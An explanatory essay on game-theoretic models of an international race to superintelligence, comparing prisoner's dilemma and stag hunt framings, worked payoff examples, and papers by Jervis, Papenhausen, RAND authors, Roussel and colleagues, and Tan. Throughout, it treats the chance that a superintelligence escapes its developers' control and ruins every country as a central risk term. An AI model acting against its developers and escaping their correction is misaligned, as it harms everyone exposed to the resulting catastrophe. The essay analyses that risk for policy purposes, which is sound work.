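# What a State Risks by Holding Back While a Rival Races Toward Advanced AI

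## The sucker's payoff and what it is made of

In game theory, the sucker's payoff is what a player gets for cooperating with someone who does not cooperate back. In the debate over advanced AI, the players are states, usually the United States and China. A state cooperates by holding back, which means slowing or stopping its own development of the most capable systems, whatever the other side does. A state races by developing AI as fast as possible, sacrificing some safety to be first to reach superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks). A state that holds back while its rival races gets the sucker's payoff, and this section describes what that state loses.

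What a state loses by holding back depends on whether its rival builds superintelligence and keeps it under control. A common answer is that the state loses everything, which fits a future in which the rival does both. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 that a state a few months behind could stay behind permanently. Hunter Ash argued in a 2026 tweet that once a rival switches on a system it can control, it is too late to respond by building one's own. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher who writes as ikaxas, quotes both of them and disagrees. If the rival fails to build superintelligence, or builds it and loses control, the state that held back has lost something else.

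### Four payoffs and two games

When two states each have two choices, there are four possible outcomes. Each cell in the table shows what the state choosing the row receives. The letters are the standard ones, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | R, the reward | S, the sucker's payoff |
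| **State races** | T, the temptation | P, the punishment |

In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. Racing alone beats mutual restraint (T > R), and racing against a rival who races beats holding back alone (P > S). So each side races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with P although both would have preferred R. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher are usually credited with discovering the game. In 1950 they had two colleagues at the RAND Corporation play it a hundred times in a row.

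In a stag hunt, R is now the highest payoff, above both T and P, and S is still the lowest. The name comes from Rousseau's description of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If one runs off after a hare, the rest get nothing. A hunter who is sure the others will stay should stay, and one who expects them to run should run too, which is why some authors call this an assurance game or a trust dilemma.

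Researchers disagree about which of the two games describes AI, and the answer depends partly on which dangers a modeller includes. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, started with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and found that conditions for cooperation could arise after adding existential and systemic risks. In both games, though, a state that knows its rival is racing does better to race. The order of the payoffs places S below P but doesn't give the size of the gap, which a state needs to know when deciding how much to stake on an unreliable rival.

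### Jervis on the cost of exploitation

The classic treatment of that distance, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), concerns armies, borders and missiles. Jervis asked what makes states more or less likely to cooperate when no authority above them can enforce a promise. The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does for its own safety make other states less safe. Jervis thought cooperation becomes more likely when states gain more from mutual restraint and less from cheating, when an arms race costs more, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. But he judged that the fear of exploitation drives the dilemma most strongly.

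Jervis made the point with a hungry hunter. A man who will starve if he does not eat today is likely to chase the hare, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions a great deal, because he cannot survive being wrong about them once. A well-fed hunter can take the chance. States are generally better placed than hunters because they are hard to destroy, and Jervis thought this one of the main reasons international life is not worse than it is.

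When being exploited would do a state little harm, it can also wait to see what its rival does and then respond, instead of having to choose at the same moment. Jervis contrasted Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could let an aggressor show his intentions before acting. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then, so it interfered early in its neighbours' affairs. Jervis read the American debate over the hydrogen bomb in the same way. The two sides disagreed about S, since opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to tolerate a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

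Governments do reason in these terms, though not always well. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson on building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, it would gain an offensive one. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and a good deal of money would be wasted. Nicholson recommended building. These three outcomes are T, S and P, but he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

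Low vulnerability does not always reduce tension. If a state is safe because it is stronger than all the others, they become alarmed and arm. Jervis thought the best arrangement is one in which a state loses little if others cheat but loses a lot in the long run if cooperation collapses. He also warned that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied the argument to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. One of their five factors that favour cooperation is "low exposure", a low expected loss from cooperating with someone who does not reciprocate. They note that exposure can be low because the bad outcome would be mild or because it is unlikely, and both possibilities matter for AI.

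Jervis thought the worst result of being exploited was loss of sovereignty, but that even this loss would be less severe if the two states shared an ideology or culture, or if the losing state's citizens expected to gain economically. His essay does not have to deal with a weapon that escapes its owner's control.

### What happens to the state that held back

If the rival races but fails because superintelligence proves harder than expected, or impossible, the restrained state ends up roughly where it started, perhaps a little behind in ordinary technology. Models of the race mostly leave this case out. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, meaning AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. It lists the chance that AGI never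 emerges as something a later model could add. Any such chance raises S towards the status quo.

If the rival does succeed in building superintelligence, it either controls the system or it doesn't. Let q be the chance of loss of control, meaning that the system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Let L be the payoff of living under a rival that dominates by means of an AI it controls, and D the payoff of catastrophe. Then, following *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*,

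S = (1 − q)L + qD

W is the payoff for winning, which means building superintelligence first and keeping control of it. If neither side builds it, nothing changes, so R is zero and the other payoffs are gains or losses relative to that.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning is worth 10, losing to the rival is worth −10, catastrophe is worth −100, and the chance of catastrophe, q, is 20%. The sucker's payoff, S, is then 0.8 × (−10) plus 0.2 × (−100), or −28. Only 8 of those 28 points come from domination by the rival, and the other 20 come from the chance that the rival's AI escapes its control and ruins both countries.

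### The cost of restraint

A state whose rival is racing cannot get R. It can hold back and get S, or race too and get P. Holding back therefore leaves it worse off by P minus S, which can be small even when S is terrible.

To see why, work out P. In the post's model each of two racing states has an even chance of getting there first, and whoever does so runs the same risk q. So P is (1 − q) times the average of W and L, plus qD. With the numbers above the average of W and L is zero and P is −20. The cost of restraint is 8, against a sucker's payoff of −28. The catastrophe term, qD, sits in both P and S and disappears when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves

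P − S = (1 − q)(W − L)/2

If its rival is racing anyway, a state that also races gains only an even chance of being the winner rather than the loser in the futures where somebody stays in control.

The difference between P and S also matters when a state doesn't know its rival's plans. Askell and her co-authors compare the expected values of cooperating and defecting. Their comparison implies that holding back is better when p(R − T) is greater than (1 − p)(P − S), where p is the probability that the rival holds back. S affects the result only through its difference from P. In the example, T is −12 (an 80% chance of 10 and a 20% chance of −100), so a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do the same.

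Abraham and colleagues built their model differently, but the loss from catastrophe cancels out there too. Each country chooses a baseline or accelerated pace, and the slower country still has some chance x, below one half, of finishing first. First place is worth A and second place B. If either country accelerates, both suffer the same loss from catastrophe, so a country that holds back against an accelerating rival is worse off by (0.5 − x)(A − B) than if it had accelerated too.

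The cancellation depends on the questionable assumption that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider the objection that most of the risk exists once a rival is racing, so joining in raises it only slightly. They decline to say whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. But they doubt that any rival is certain to, and they think one side's restraint makes the other less likely to race. S doesn't include this effect because it is calculated with the rival's choice fixed. If joining the race does add to the danger, P falls. In the example, if a two-sided race raised the chance of loss of control from 20% to more than 28%, P would drop below S and the state would do better to hold back even against a racing rival.

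A state that holds back also gives up or delays AI's benefits, such as faster economic growth and cures for disease, and most models leave this out.

### How bad, how likely, and for whom

The case for racing usually rests on the claim that L, life under a dominant rival, would be intolerable. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a state that puts its own survival above everything else, and so rates subjection to a rival as equal to D, the extinction of humanity. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. A state with these values would build, because building halves its chance of the worst outcome. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when asked to weigh the fear that the first atomic test might burn off the atmosphere. He preferred Nazi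 slavery to any chance of ending mankind.

Setting L equal to D in the example, at −100, raises the cost of restraint from 8 to 44. The state should then hold back only if it is about 79% sure its rival will too, where 40% was enough before. (Katzke and Futerman still regard AI as a stag hunt, because they think racing also risks war and endangers the racing state's own political system.) By contrast, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that losing is much less bad if AI gives no decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear powers. The losers could then resist together, and might catch up. Abraham and her colleagues go further and make B positive, since a country that comes second can still use the technology as it spreads. If L is mild enough, the cost of restraint is small whatever else is true.

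A higher q makes the sucker's payoff worse but restraint easier to justify. If q is 5% in the example, T rises to 4.5, above R. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and restraint is never the better choice, however much the state trusts its rival. If q is 50%, S sinks to −55, nearly twice as bad as before, but the state should hold back if it thinks its rival has even slightly more than a 10% chance of doing the same. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, pictures cities racing to haul wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The other cities' efforts are no evidence of what is inside, just as a rival's racing is no evidence of the size of q.

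All of this assumes that D falls on everyone. If an uncontrolled AI harmed only the country that built it, the restrained state would risk only domination. With q back at 20% and L at −10, S would be −8. A state that joined the race would have a 10% chance of bringing the catastrophe on itself, so P would be −10. Holding back would then be better whatever the rival did. Spillover, the harm from one state's AI project that falls on other states, exposes the restrained state to the catastrophe as well.

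## Formal models of whether to hold back

The payoffs W, L and D come from the post by Vaughn Papenhausen (ikaxas), who asked how likely a catastrophe has to be before the AI race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. The answer is a single fraction that doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival. But the severity of losing does affect how much a state has to trust its rival, and it affects nearly everything in models where "holding back" means going slowly rather than stopping.

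### When the race becomes a stag hunt

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a state whose rival holds back can hold back too, in which case nobody builds superintelligence and it gets R, which is zero. Or it can race alone, and win with probability 1 − q or bring on a catastrophe with probability q:

T = (1 − q)W + qD

The rival cannot dominate anyone here, because it isn't building anything. Racing alone is a bet between W and D, and since D is negative, the bet is worth less than zero when

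q > W / (W + |D|)

The game is a stag hunt above this threshold and a prisoner's dilemma below it. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Papenhausen was answering a tweet in which Hunter Ash wrote that the logic of deterrence fails for AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash's claim is right only for someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than victory is good.

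The threshold does not depend on L, which measures how bad losing would be, or on the odds of winning a two-sided race. A person who dreads Chinese domination ten times as much as Papenhausen does will arrive at the same threshold. So the prospect of an unbearable loss, which is the usual argument for racing, cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Ash argues that nuclear deterrence works because a state can build bombs without firing them, whereas switching on a superintelligence is building and firing at once. Papenhausen replies with two sets of numbers. Suppose a bomb costs 1 to build, and a state with the only bomb can take 2 from its rival. A state that builds alone gets 1 (T), and its rival gets −2 (S). Each gets 0 if neither builds (R) and −1 if both do (P), which makes building a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs for firing are different once both sides can retaliate.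 A state that strikes first gets −2, because the victim hits back. If both strike, each gets −4, and a state that waits to be struck gets −5. These payoffs make firing a stag hunt, in which peace is one of the stable outcomes. An AI race above the threshold has the same structure, with the danger of losing control in place of the danger of retaliation.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. From these estimates, Papenhausen infers that an agreement with China should be possible, at least in game theory. At 10%, the chance reaches the threshold only if D is at least nine times W. One reader of Papenhausen's post objected that W might be as large as D or larger, since the winner could spend the resources of the whole reachable universe on its own values. The reader also doubted that real decision-makers make such calculations. The players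 are governments, whose estimates may be very different from a chief executive's.

When q is very low, the game can change again, this time to one called deadlock. If winning would help a state more than losing would hurt it, both sides may prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. With W at 1, L at −0.2 and D at −10, this happens when q is below about 4%.

### How sure a state must be of its rival

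A stag hunt has two stable outcomes, and knowing that the game is a stag hunt doesn't tell a state which one to expect. It has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. Rearranging the comparison that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield use for companies gives the lowest probability at which holding back is the better choice:

required confidence = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

The numerator, P − S, is what a state loses by holding back while its rival races, and R − T is what it gains by holding back when its rival does too. L, the value of life under the rival, affects only P − S. Suppose W = 1, D = −10, R = 0 and q = 20%. Racing alone is then worth −1.2, so R − T is 1.2 for any L, while P − S is 0.4 × (1 − L). If L is −0.2, P − S is 0.48, and the required confidence that the rival will hold back is 0.48/1.68, or 29%. It rises to 40% at L = −1 and 67% at L = −5.

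The table repeats the calculation for other values of q. This illustrative calculation uses Papenhausen's formulas with invented inputs and is not a result from the post.

| Life under a dominant rival (L) | q = 10% | q = 20% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 84% | 29% | 6% |
| −1 | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| −5 | 96% | 67% | 25% |

For these payoffs the threshold is one in eleven, so the game is already a stag hunt when q is 10%. But at that level a state would have to be 84% to 96% sure that its rival would hold back too before holding back made sense. Just above the threshold, an agreement is feasible only between states that are almost certain of each other, and q must be well above it before imperfect trust is enough. Papenhausen says that verification and assurance are the hard part, but the post's headline figure of 10% can easily give the impression that a modest fear of catastrophe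 is enough for an agreement.

The argument about L matters most in the middle column. Suppose two officials agree that there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and that their rival is 50% likely to hold back. The one who thinks domination would be an unpleasant but bearable loss should favour restraint, while the one who thinks it would be five times as bad as victory is good should favour racing.

The better a state's odds of winning, the surer it must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. With q at 20% and L at −1, a state that would win a two-sided race 80% of the time needs to be 52% sure, while one that would win only 20% of the time needs to be 21% sure. The likely loser gives up little by holding back, since it would probably lose the race anyway.

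### Payoffs chosen by argument

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with whole-number payoffs that represent the case for racing to AGI, then change a number after each argument they make. They don't derive the payoffs from probabilities. The last column below follows from their figures but is not in their paper.

| Stage of the argument | T | R | P | S | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
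| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Restraint never pays |
| After the risks of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Restraint never pays |
| After doubts about decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| After deterrence and cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

Their opening table is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. They then lower P, the payoff when both sides race, from 2 to 1 because they think racing is more dangerous than its advocates allow. One reason is that AI might help a country find its enemy's nuclear submarines, which would weaken deterrence just as a race was raising tension. They also argue that much safety research is useful only if developers can stop when a test reveals a problem, which a racing developer can't do. They add that laws and institutions adapt slowly, however fast the technology moves.

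None of this changes the game, because with P at 1, racing is still better than holding back, whether the rival races or not. The game starts to change when they take a point off T because they doubt that winning would bring a decisive advantage. Racing alone is now worth no more than mutual restraint. Finally, they raise R from 3 to 5, arguing that states can reduce the risks through agreements and perhaps through deterrence, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

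The result depends mostly on that last step, which a sceptic about agreements with China would not grant. The other steps can be questioned in both directions. S stays at 0 throughout, but if a winner might not be able to dominate, the loser should lose less, and raising S by the same one point would make it equal to P. Holding back while the rival races would then be no worse than racing too. On the other hand, the paper counts the risks of racing only when both sides race. A single racer could also lose control of its AI, and including that risk would lower both T and S. The numbers are illustrative, as the paper more or less admits, and it would be a mistake to treat 33% as an estimate.

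If the rival is certain to race, the paper's own figures favour racing too, since racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave the question open, partly because human extinction may be far worse than a rival's decisive advantage, a possibility their tables leave out. That consideration favours restraint only if joining the race makes extinction more likely. They also point out that a state that isn't racing can still use sanctions, inducements or the threat of sabotage to make its rival stop, which a table with two choices doesn't include.

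Katzke and Futerman also present AI as a stag hunt, but their printed table needs correcting. It looks like this:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell conventionally belongs to the player choosing the row, as in the stag hunt in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Under that convention, Katzke and Futerman's table contains no dilemma. A state that cooperates gets 10 instead of 0 if its rival cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival defects, so it should hold back whatever its rival does. But they write that if one player defects, the other does better to defect too. The table matches this only if the first number belongs to the column player, in which case R is 10, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0. The payoffs were probably just transposed,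 but a reader who took the table at face value would conclude that a state does better by holding back alone than by joining the race.

With the numbers in the right order, a state needs only one-in-nine (11%) confidence that its rival will also hold back. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's stag hunt, which has the same S, P and T but sets R at 3, it needs 50%. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that a state can accept more doubt about its rival as the gap in payoffs between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens. They think that gap is enormous for superintelligence, so even far-from-perfect verification could be good enough.

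Their rule holds for many changes to the payoffs, but not for a change in L. In the example above, with q at 20%, moving L from −1 to −5 lowers P from −2 to −3.6. The gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race gets wider, and yet the required confidence rises from 40% to 67%, because S has fallen faster than P. This matters for their paper in particular. They assume that states rate subjection to a rival as badly as extinction, which is L at its very worst. With W at 1 and both L and D at −10, the chance of catastrophe would have to be about 82% to bring the required confidence down to their one in nine. (They would count war and the collapse of the racing state's own democracy as catastrophes too, so their figure for q would be higher than one for loss of control alone.)

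They are more convincing about what could supply the confidence. A promise between states can't change the payoffs when survival is at stake, because no loss of face from breaking it would outweigh survival. Inspection and surveillance raise p without changing the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres, though they concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

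### Two models from RAND

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, restraint means developing AGI at a baseline pace. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of first place from one half to 1 − x, but brings the catastrophic loss, c, on both countries. With A and B again the values of first and second place, breaking away is a bad idea, and mutual restraint is stable, when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

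The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c. The same expression is the loss from restraint, so the required confidence simplifies to (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. Suppose first place (A) is worth 10, second place (B) is worth 2, and a country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival wins 30% of the time (x = 0.3). The loss from restraint is then 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. If the catastrophic loss (c) is 2, a country must be 80% sure that its rival will also keep to the baseline. If c is 16, 10% is enough.

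In RAND's model, unlike Papenhausen's, the value of losing helps determine which game the two states are playing, because the models define restraint differently. In Papenhausen's model, two states that hold back build nothing, so neither can be dominated. In RAND's, two states that hold back still move toward AGI, and one of them will come second. Breaking away reduces a state's chance of coming second, so the incentive to do it grows as second place gets worse. A treaty that stops development altogether, rather than just slowing it, removes this incentive.

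Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds. In each round AGI arrives or fails to arrive, and if it fails the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI. Let n be the chance that it fails to arrive in a given round, and let I be the extra return a country makes each round by accelerating while the other does not. If countries choose a pace and stick to it, their condition for stable restraint becomes

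c − (0.5 − x)(A − B) > I × n/(1 − n)

The fraction n/(1 − n) is the average number of rounds before the one in which AGI arrives. If n is 90%, that average is nine, and if accelerating earns an extra 1 per round, c must be above 10.6 in the example rather than 1.6. Even a country that fears AGI might therefore race for the profits along the way. If accelerating loses money before AGI arrives, I is negative and restraint gets easier.

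A country can also set its pace according to what its rival has done. For example, it can keep to the baseline until the rival accelerates, and then accelerate for good. Abraham and colleagues find that this strategy can sustain cooperation if AGI is unlikely in any one round and both countries earn more in the meantime from mutual restraint than from a mutual race. The threat of acceleration does not deter cheating that would go undetected. It is weakest near the end, when a single round of acceleration might produce AGI and leave the other country no chance to respond.

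The model's least realistic feature may be that both countries assess the risks and rewards identically. In the example, a country that puts the catastrophic loss at 16 would willingly join an agreement, but one that puts it at 1 would accelerate whatever the other did. The cautious country would then face a rival that was certain to race, and agreement among its own experts, however strong, would not help.

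Root, also at RAND, gets a gloomier result by letting the United States and China interfere with each other. In the one-shot version of the game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Repeated play can lead to cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues, but it does not here. Misuse, misalignment and proliferation are among the risks that could still make room for cooperation.

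### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) set out to show in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Theirs is the only one of these models in which holding back can benefit a state even if its rival is certain to race. Leonard Dung is one of the seven authors, and two others work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025.

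Two states each choose to pause or to race. A state that wins safely gets 1, a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − w, and if the winner loses control, both get −C. Here w is the winner's advantage, written as a capital W in the original but in lowercase here to distinguish it from Papenhausen's payoff for victory.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard | 0 at parity, no upper limit |
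| w | Winner's advantage over a safe loser | 0 to 1 |
| C | Cost of catastrophe, relative to the value of a safe win | Can be far above 1 |
| σ | Technological uncertainty | Above 0 |
| s | Chance that the winner keeps control | 1 if it paused, 0.85 if it raced |

The figure of 0.85 means that a state which races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. Roussel and colleagues defend it with surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes at least a 10% chance. The surveys make 15% a reasonable guess, but that number can't be derived from them.

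If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half at parity. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. With σ at 0.1, B is 1.5, so at parity the racer's odds go from even to about 4.5 to 1, and the pausing state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%.

From these pieces the authors derive two thresholds for C. Let λ be the chance that a state would lose if both sides made the same choice. A state whose rival pauses should pause too if

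C ≥ [w/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × λ − 1

and it should pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sw/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × λ − 1

At parity, λ is one half. With w = 1 and σ = 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6 for joining a rival's pause and about 8.9 for pausing while the rival races. The table shows how both thresholds change.

| At parity, with s = 0.85 | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
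|---|---|---|
| w = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| w = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| w = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

In the top row, when C is below 1.6 both states race, a world that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. When it is above 8.9 both pause, which they call Safe Harmony. In between lies Trust, their name for the stag hunt, and it covers a wide range of cases. If C is 2, a state must be about 79% sure that its rival will pause. If C is 5, it needs only 20%, and if C is 8, about 3%. (These percentages follow from their payoffs, though they do not calculate them.)

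The remaining world, Subversion, appears only when one side is ahead. With a lead of Δ = 0.2, and again σ = 0.1 and w = 1, the frontrunner would have an 88% chance of winning if both sides made the same choice. Once C is above about 1.4, the frontrunner does better to pause even if the laggard races. The laggard keeps racing, even if the frontrunner pauses, until C passes about 3.6. Between those values, the frontrunner knowingly takes the sucker's payoff because it still has a 62% chance of finishing first, and there is no catastrophe if it does.

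So a lead makes restraint easier in this model, whereas on Papenhausen's assumptions the state most likely to win has the most to lose by standing aside. The difference comes entirely from the chance of winning that each model gives a pausing state. If that chance were zero, pausing against a racer would never be worthwhile in this model either, however terrible the catastrophe, because the pausing state would give up its hope of winning without being able to prevent the catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as temporarily halting development to maximise safety. It is hard to see how a state that had really halted could still win nearly one time in five against an equally matched racer. The figure fits a state that continues development with more care, in which case the result supports cautious development more than a moratorium.

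In Roussel and colleagues' model, a larger σ makes the outcome depend less on who is ahead and who cuts corners. With σ at 0.2, a pausing state wins 32% of the time against an equal that races, which is why the threshold falls from 8.9 to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues present σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and conclude that such doubt favours a pause. But in their formulas the two sides' chances of winning always add up to 1, so somebody always builds it. Real doubt about whether superintelligence is possible might also favour restraint, but the model does not include it.

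Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. These are signs of growing concern, but we can't tell from them whether any government puts C nearer to 1 or to 9.

### Assumed payoffs, a single choice and a single mind

Nobody has measured the payoffs in any of these models. Papenhausen makes losing exactly as bad as winning is good, Katzke and Futerman make it as bad as extinction, and Abraham and colleagues make it a gain. The three stag hunts with whole-number payoffs require confidence of 11%, 33% and 50%, and the differences reflect what each model was meant to illustrate. The models are useful for showing which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but a government can't use them to find out how bad the sucker's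 payoff would be, because that payoff is an input.

In all of these models except RAND's repeated games, each side also chooses only once, so a state that holds back does so for good while its rival races to the finish. A real government could pause for six months, watch what its rival did, and start again. Its loss would depend on how quickly it noticed the race and how much ground it could recover. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a game with many moves, a state would pause until the safety gained by waiting longer no longer outweighed the added risk of being overtaken. They also note that a state that has lost the race may still build its own superintelligence and could lose control of it, and that continuing development with more attention to safety might be the best choice under some conditions. More players would probably make restraint harder.

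Lastly, the models treat each state as a single actor with one set of payoffs. Roussel and colleagues point to the American presidency, where the party in power is also playing a four-year game against the other party and may do things to win it that hurt the country in the long run. A commenter on Papenhausen's post raised the interests of individual leaders, remarking that an ageing leader might see fast progress as the difference between dying and living more or less for ever, which would make W very large for that person. Papenhausen answered that few people in government think this way, though the heads of AI companies might. The commenter also suspected that most people would do well in the long run under whoever controlled a superintelligence, but that the winner's political enemies would fare worst in the short term. If so, L may be much lower for the people who decide whether to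 race than for the people they govern.

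## When the rival's disaster would also be one's own

Once a rival is racing, a state can lose more by holding back if an AI that escaped its developers would ruin every country than if it would ruin only the country that built it, even though the shared danger seems to give every country a reason to be careful. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing to the rival −1 and catastrophe −10. Whoever builds superintelligence first has a 10% chance of losing control of it, and a state that joins the race has an even chance of being first. If the catastrophe struck only the country that built the AI, a state could expect −0.9 from holding back and −0.5 from racing, so holding back would leave it 0.4 worse off. If the catastrophe struck everyone, it could expect −1.9 from holding back and −1 from racing, a difference of 0.9. The difference grows because spillover raises the risk of ruin from zero to 10%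 for a state that holds back, but only from 5% to 10% for a state in the race, which might have caused the disaster itself.

### Tan's suicide region

David Tan, who works on finance at Macquarie University, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised May 2026) that no catastrophe, however large, will deter a state once the race is under way. He treats the race to AGI as a timing problem in which two states are close to having an AGI and each must decide when to switch it on. Waiting leaves time for safety research, which lowers the chance of losing control, quickly at first and then more slowly. But the other state may switch its own on in the meantime.

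Tan calls the state that deploys first the leader and the other the follower. Let V be the value of an AGI that stays under control, I the cost of building it, and f the share of V that goes to the follower. With q and D again standing for the chance and the payoff of catastrophe, Tan's payoffs are

leader = (1 − q)(1 − f)V + qD − I

follower = (1 − q)fV + qD

Tan puts f close to zero because he expects the first AGI to give its owner a decisive advantage. A follower who escapes catastrophe therefore gets almost nothing.

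A state that expects its rival to deploy has to compare leading with following. The term qD is in both payoffs, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Leading is better as soon as

V > I / [(1 − q)(1 − 2f)]

and D is nowhere in the formula. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. He contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect the peace to continue. Catastrophe then counts only against striking, and the worse it would be, the stronger the deterrent.

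Whether deployment is worth doing at all is a separate matter. The leader expects to come out ahead only if

V > (I + q|D|) / [(1 − q)(1 − f)]

This second threshold does depend on D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. A state there deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first.

Suppose I is 1, q is 20% and the follower gets nothing. Leading beats following once V passes 1.25. If catastrophe is worth −10, deployment doesn't pay for itself until V reaches 3.75, so an AGI worth 3 falls in the suicide region. Deploying it first gives −0.6, and waiting for the rival to deploy gives −2. If catastrophe is worth −100, the upper threshold rises to 26.25 while the lower one stays at 1.25. The region widens as the disaster gets worse. (Tan's proposition subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, a slip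 that doesn't affect the result.)

In a shorter version for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan writes that nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but that the calculation changes when the prize is the world. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result for companies in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms race when the market is above a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

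Tan also thinks his theory fits what happened in 2024 and 2025, when the United States and China sped up just as researchers were warning of extinction. This is weak evidence, because the two governments may not have believed the warnings, in which case they would have sped up whether or not the losses cancel.

The suicide region is also where two states have the most to gain by stopping together. If the cost of building is small and the follower gets nothing, Tan's upper threshold is the point at which Papenhausen's game becomes a stag hunt. Inside the region, neither state would deploy if it were sure the other wouldn't. A worse catastrophe therefore makes a mutual halt attractive in more cases, but it doesn't make a state more willing to hold back alone.

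Tan explains his disagreement with Abraham and colleagues in much the same way. They model a choice made before the race begins, while his game starts with the rival already accelerating. But he then concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs, and this doesn't follow, as his own discussion of monitoring shows. If inspectors confirm that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, he writes, a state can stop worrying about being second and go back to weighing benefits against drawbacks. He expects this to last only until one side is close to deploying, since a laggard that can see the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

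### Liability, prize sharing and smaller disasters

One of Tan's two remedies is to make the leader pay a penalty that the follower doesn't. Before deploying, a state or company would deposit money with an independent custodian, and it would lose the deposit if it deployed without a safety certificate. Because only the leader would pay, the penalty doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be twice |D|, since the catastrophe would hit two players and neither loss affects decisions in the unregulated race.

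Tan admits that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, but he thinks smaller deposits would still delay deployment and would be most useful against disasters that people survive. Even the full deposit would raise the leader's own break-even point by as much as it raises the point at which the leader prefers to deploy, so a state would still deploy at an expected loss to itself. The deposit does rule out deployment that harms the two states taken together. It also requires an authority that can take money from both states, and no authority has that power over Washington and Beijing.

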